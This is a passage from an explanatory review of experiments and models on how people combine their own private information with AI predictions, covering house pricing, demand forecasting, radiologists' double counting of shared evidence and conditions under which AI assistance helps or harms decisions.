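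The risk that Holstein and colleagues call "overshooting" remains, because a warning can lower trust in good advice as well as bad. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a 400-person experiment that tested a permanent disclaimer and two other ways of discouraging overreliance on a language model. All three reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but they generally didn't make people better at judging when to rely on the advice.

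### Why the prompts may not have helped

Holstein and colleagues offer several explanations for the lack of a clear improvement. With only eight features, people could look through them all in a few seconds, whereas a hotline worker has hundreds. Immediate feedback during training also let people discover which features the model was missing. Both fit the finding that people without prompts already used bathrooms and material, so the prompts could add little.

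They expect prompts might help more where people have more to read and get no quick feedback. This is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't test it, because everyone had the same eight features and the same feedback. Removing feedback could also make things worse, because a prompt might lead people to double count and they would never find out they were wrong.

The type of missing feature matters for the same reason. Holstein and colleagues saw no sign of double counting, but they point out that heating was an easy case. It barely varied among the training houses, so people could quickly learn to ignore it. A redundant feature that varied from house to house would be a harder test.

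The prompt was also the same for every house, so it told people what the model lacked but not which predictions were likely to be wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could see a model's inner workings were worse at correcting a large mistake. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it badly overvalued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. When the researchers added a message pointing out that such an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage essentially disappeared. The message only helped people catch up with those who could not see inside the model, but the result suggests that a prompt may be more useful when it singles out the cases that need attention.

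Holstein and colleagues also warn against judging prompts by average accuracy alone. Two teams can be equally accurate overall but make mistakes on different groups of people, so a prompt that changes how people combine information could make decisions more or less fair without affecting the average. A prompt might also make the procedure fairer if it ensures that people consider important information before they decide. The experiment did not measure either kind of fairness, and the researchers leave both for future research.

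## Other experiments on information that only the person has

Participants in the house price experiment could read the features the model lacked from a table, but a doctor or hotline worker usually has to form an impression. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) came closer to that situation in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* by showing people, but not the model, a photograph of each house.

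### Photographs the model never saw

Their model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It predicted a house's listing price from the street, the city, the floor area and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers recruited 120 people online and split them into two groups of 60. Both groups saw the same facts as the model, and one also saw a picture of the outside of the house. After two practice houses, participants priced 15 more. For each house, they gave their own estimate, saw the model's prediction with an uncertainty range, and then adjusted that prediction to give a final answer.

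| Average error | Without photographs | With photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| Model alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Person with the model | $160,095 | $148,009 |

With photographs, people using the model did better than the model alone and better than they did unaided, which is complementary performance. Without photographs, their advantage over the model was $2,985, which is not clearly different from zero.

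The researchers removed people who entered prices above $2 million and other outliers, which left 53 people who didn't see photographs and 48 who did. If the photographs led a few people to make wild guesses, removing those people would make the photographs look more useful than they were. Everyone also priced the same 15 houses, so we can use the significance tests to generalize to other people but not to other houses.

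In Ames, a material rating of 8 out of 10 was someone's judgment, already expressed as a number that people could compare across houses. A photograph shows many features at once and no numbers, so the viewer has to notice the useful part, work out whether the model already has it, and put a dollar value on it. The rough size of the house, for example, overlaps with what the model has, while the state of the paintwork probably doesn't. Holstein and colleagues intended their prompts for the kind of impression a photograph gives, and showed explicit values only to simulate such impressions.

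People managed this only partly. The photographs improved their own estimates by $50,772 but their final answers by $12,086. Overlap with the model's information could explain some of the difference, but the way people combined the two estimates also mattered. Hemmer and colleagues calculated how much people could have gained by using their own estimate whenever it was closer than the model's. With photographs, this potential gain averaged $61,970 per house. People achieved 45% of it, compared with 34% of a smaller potential gain without photographs. But they also lost $12,789 on balance, mainly on houses where their final answer was worse than the model's prediction.

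Having extra information didn't seem to make people dismiss the model, even though algorithm aversion might have led them to. Their gains and losses look more like the result of averaging their guesses with the model's, which helps when a person's guess is better than the model's and hurts when it is worse.

### Why averaging wastes private information

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, studied this habit directly. They call it naive advice weighting, where people average their own guess with the algorithm's using the same weights every time, no matter how much information they have that the algorithm lacks.

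In their task, people predicted the demand for products. The true demand was

$$131 + 1.6A + 0.75B + \text{noise}$$

People saw both A and B, but the algorithm used only A. Suppose A is 50, so that the algorithm predicts 131 + 80 = 211. The best prediction then depends on B:

| | B = 100 | B = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's prediction | 211 | 211 |
| Person's first guess | 260 | 235 |
| Halfway between the two | 235.5 | 223 |
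| Best prediction | 286 | 214 |
| Weight on own guess needed to reach it | 1.53 | 0.125 |

When B is 100, the person has noticed that demand should be higher than 211, but their first guess of 260 is still too low. No average of 211 and 260 can reach 286. The person would have to raise their guess further above the algorithm's figure, which looks like the wrong response to advice. When B is 4, the algorithm's figure leaves out almost nothing, and the person should move most of the way to 211. Someone who always moves halfway to the algorithm's figure follows it too closely when B is 100 and not closely enough when B is 4.

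A better method is to start from the algorithm's figure and add the effect of B, which is 75 in the first case and 3 in the second. The person then doesn't need a first guess. One participant in Ames who saw continuous prompts described doing something similar.

The first study had 359 participants, who each made predictions for 20 products. They tended towards naive advice weighting, which made their errors 20% to 61% larger when the value of B varied. The second study, with 521 participants, tested feature transparency, which means telling people which features the model uses. Telling people that the algorithm used only A cut error by 25%, although they still had no access to its formula. A third study also encouraged people to depart from the algorithm's prediction only because of their private information, instead of averaging its prediction with their own. This cut error by 34%. The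 25% and 34% come from separate experiments, so the difference between them is only a rough guide to how much the extra instruction added.

### Comparing the two notices

Telling people that an algorithm uses only A also tells them that it lacks B. This message clearly improved accuracy, but the reflection prompt in Ames, which said nearly the same thing, did not.

Holstein and colleagues partly attribute their null result to the small number of features and the feedback during training. But people in the demand task had only two features and constant feedback, and the notice still helped them, so these two factors can't explain the null result by themselves. They might still contribute in combination with something else about the Ames task, for which there are three obvious candidates.

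One is familiarity with the features: most people know that an extra bathroom or a better finish makes a house more expensive, but the letters A and B give no such clue. People had to learn from the outcomes what each feature did while also working out what the algorithm was doing, so a sentence about the algorithm's inputs removed a source of confusion.

The features in the demand task were also independent of each other, so once people knew that the algorithm lacked B, the right correction was 0.75B whatever the value of A. In Ames the right correction was harder to judge, because the missing features overlapped with those the model had.

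Finally, the value of the private information varied widely between products. The right correction is 3 when B = 4 and 75 when B = 100, so using a constant weight causes large errors, and people can do much better by varying it. If the missing features mattered about equally for most of the Ames houses, averaging would have caused smaller errors there. Holstein and colleagues balanced the houses by the direction of the correction, but we can't infer from this how much its size varied.

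Familiarity seems the most likely reason for the null result, because the people without prompts were already using the information the prompts pointed out. Independence may explain why the other notice worked so well, since people who acted on it had little chance of overcorrecting. However, no experiment has varied these differences one at a time, and the Ames estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit from continuous prompts. The two results are therefore less contradictory than they first appear.

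A natural next experiment would repeat the demand task with A and B correlated, as age and central heating are in Town B. The notice that the algorithm used only A would still be true, but it might lead people to double count the information that A and B share.

### Double counting by radiologists

The best-known evidence that experts make this kind of mistake comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023). In this experiment, 227 professional radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions from past chest X-rays. Depending on the case, a radiologist saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI did not have the clinical history, which included the treating doctor's reasons for concern, vital signs and laboratory results.

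Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the combined assessments of five experienced chest radiologists. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Their average accuracy did improve when they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have.

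Their estimates moved towards the AI's, so the radiologists weren't ignoring it. The AI's predictions helped when it was very confident and made things worse when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and made things worse for those who were confident.

In the latest revision of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) attribute this pattern to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own reading even though both came partly from the same X-ray. The second error counts the shared evidence twice. For example, a radiologist might start from a 50% chance that a patient has a disease and raise it to 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, after seeing an X-ray. An AI that reads the same X-ray might also arrive at 75%. If the two judgments used separate evidence, the radiologist could multiply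 the odds to get 9 to 1, or 90%, but if both rest on the same shadow in the image, the right estimate is still 75%.

A person who only underweights the AI still gains from seeing its predictions, though less than they could. Neglecting the shared evidence, however, can make a person less accurate than they would have been without the AI, so the researchers needed this second error to explain the cases in which the predictions reduced accuracy.

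A notice about inputs probably wouldn't be enough to fix this. A radiologist would presumably already assume that an AI tool for chest X-rays had looked at the X-ray. Someone can know that two opinions share evidence without knowing how much they share, and a reflection prompt is hard to act on for the same reason.

The researchers also found that, given how the radiologists actually behaved, the best way to divide the cases was to send most of them to either a radiologist without AI or the AI alone. If radiologists combined the information correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist with AI.

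The accuracy comparison is now mainly of historical interest, because the AI was an image classifier published in 2019. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people update their beliefs after an AI recommendation, also found the underweighting in its own participants and re-analysed the radiologists' data.

Reliance can also change a lot with experience. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the cases the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. The drop doesn't show that they got better at combining the AI's reading with their own, because they may have come to agree with the tool out of habit.

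When radiologists overrode the AI and diagnosed a clot it had not flagged, the radiologist and the AI agreed that 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days showed no clot. Some of the original diagnoses may have been false alarms, but treatment could have dissolved a real clot by then, and patients who have a second scan may not be typical.

### When overlap makes AI assistance harmful

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model how much overlap it takes for AI assistance to do more harm than good. They define the value of some information, v, as the most it could reduce a decision-maker's expected loss if used perfectly. For a person who already has information H, the value of adding the AI's signal A is

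$$v(A \mid H) = v(A, H) - v(H)$$

This reverses the added-value condition by measuring what the AI adds to the person. That added value can be much smaller than the AI's value on its own if the person already has most of the AI's information. It can also be larger. With a rare disease, for example, the doctor's observations and the AI's analysis might justify treatment only when combined.

A person who uses the AI's signal imperfectly loses some of this value. Amin and colleagues call the loss a behavioural penalty. AI assistance is harmful when the penalty is larger than v(A | H). In their main model, the penalty comes from treating the AI's signal as independent when it isn't. The size of the penalty depends on the overlap, the share of the AI's information that is redundant given what the person knows.

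At low overlap, people benefit from the AI even though they combine the information badly. At intermediate overlap, a weak AI makes their decisions worse, because it adds little and they double count the information they share with it. A stronger AI adds enough to outweigh this mistake. At high overlap, AI assistance is never the best arrangement. The person should decide alone if the AI is weak, and the AI should decide alone if it is strong.

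In all three cases, the model implies that the AI alone will eventually do best if it keeps improving and people keep making the same mistake. People may learn to avoid that mistake, though. Amin and colleagues say that learning to use AI well could delay the point at which the AI alone does best, and the novices who trained for child maltreatment screening changed their behaviour with fairly little practice. The model also assumes that overlap stays about the same as AI improves, because the AI draws on a fixed pool of accessible sources. Giving the AI a new kind of input, such as the hotline call itself, would change that pool.

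Even people who avoid double counting may struggle if they don't know how good the AI is. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) considers a rational person who wants a rule for using an AI's prediction. The rule must be guaranteed to do no worse than ignoring the prediction, and must do better in at least some of the situations the person thinks possible. If the person knew exactly how the AI's predictions related to the truth, any information that wasn't redundant would help. Without that knowledge, much depends on whether the person and the AI tend to make the same errors.

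If their errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, a cautious rule works. The person removes the part of the AI's prediction that they could have predicted from their own, and makes a small adjustment based on what is left. The only other requirement is that the AI's predictions have at least some minimum positive relationship with the truth. If the errors may be positively correlated, a guaranteed improvement is possible only when

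$$\gamma < \delta \times \frac{\text{variance of the person's errors}}{\text{variance of the person's judgments}}$$

Here γ is the largest covariance between the two sets of errors that the person considers possible, and δ is the smallest covariance between the AI's predictions and the truth. If δ is 1, γ must be below 0.5 when errors account for half the variance in the person's judgments, and below 0.1 when they account for a tenth. So the more accurate a person is, the less their errors can covary with the AI's if they are to benefit safely from it.

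Byun and Wilder compared people's predictions with those of large language models on forecasting and social science benchmarks, and found that the people's errors were positively correlated with the models' errors. Asking the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't consistently remove it.

Changing how a model is trained may help more. In a second experiment, Hemmer and colleagues compared two image classifiers, one of which they had trained to do well on images that people found difficult. Each classifier alone got about 27% of the 15 test images wrong. People got 25% wrong when working with the ordinary classifier and 15% wrong with the specially trained one. The researchers had picked the images so that the two classifiers were equally accurate and made different mistakes, which means the benefit would probably be smaller on ordinary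 images.

Guo, Wu and colleagues applied the same principle to explanations. They found that highlighting information people were not already using reduced their errors more than a standard explanation of the AI's prediction did.
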